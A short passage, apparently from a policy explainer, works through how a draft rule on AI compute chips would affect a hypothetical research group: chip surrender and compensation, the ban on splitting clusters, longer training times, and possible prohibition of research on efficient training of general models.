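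The group could avoid registration by surrendering 48 of its chips and keeping 16. Full compensation for the 48 would be about $1.5 million. The group couldn't lend them to three neighboring departments instead, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rules. With 16 chips, the 19-day run in the table would take 77 days, and it would still need approval because that requirement depends on the size of the run.

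The effect also depends on what the group studies. If it trains models to read medical scans, an annual license and a shared cluster would let it continue with some delay. If it studies how to train general models with less computation, the draft could prohibit the research, and neither compensation for the chips nor time on a public machine would allow the group to continue it.
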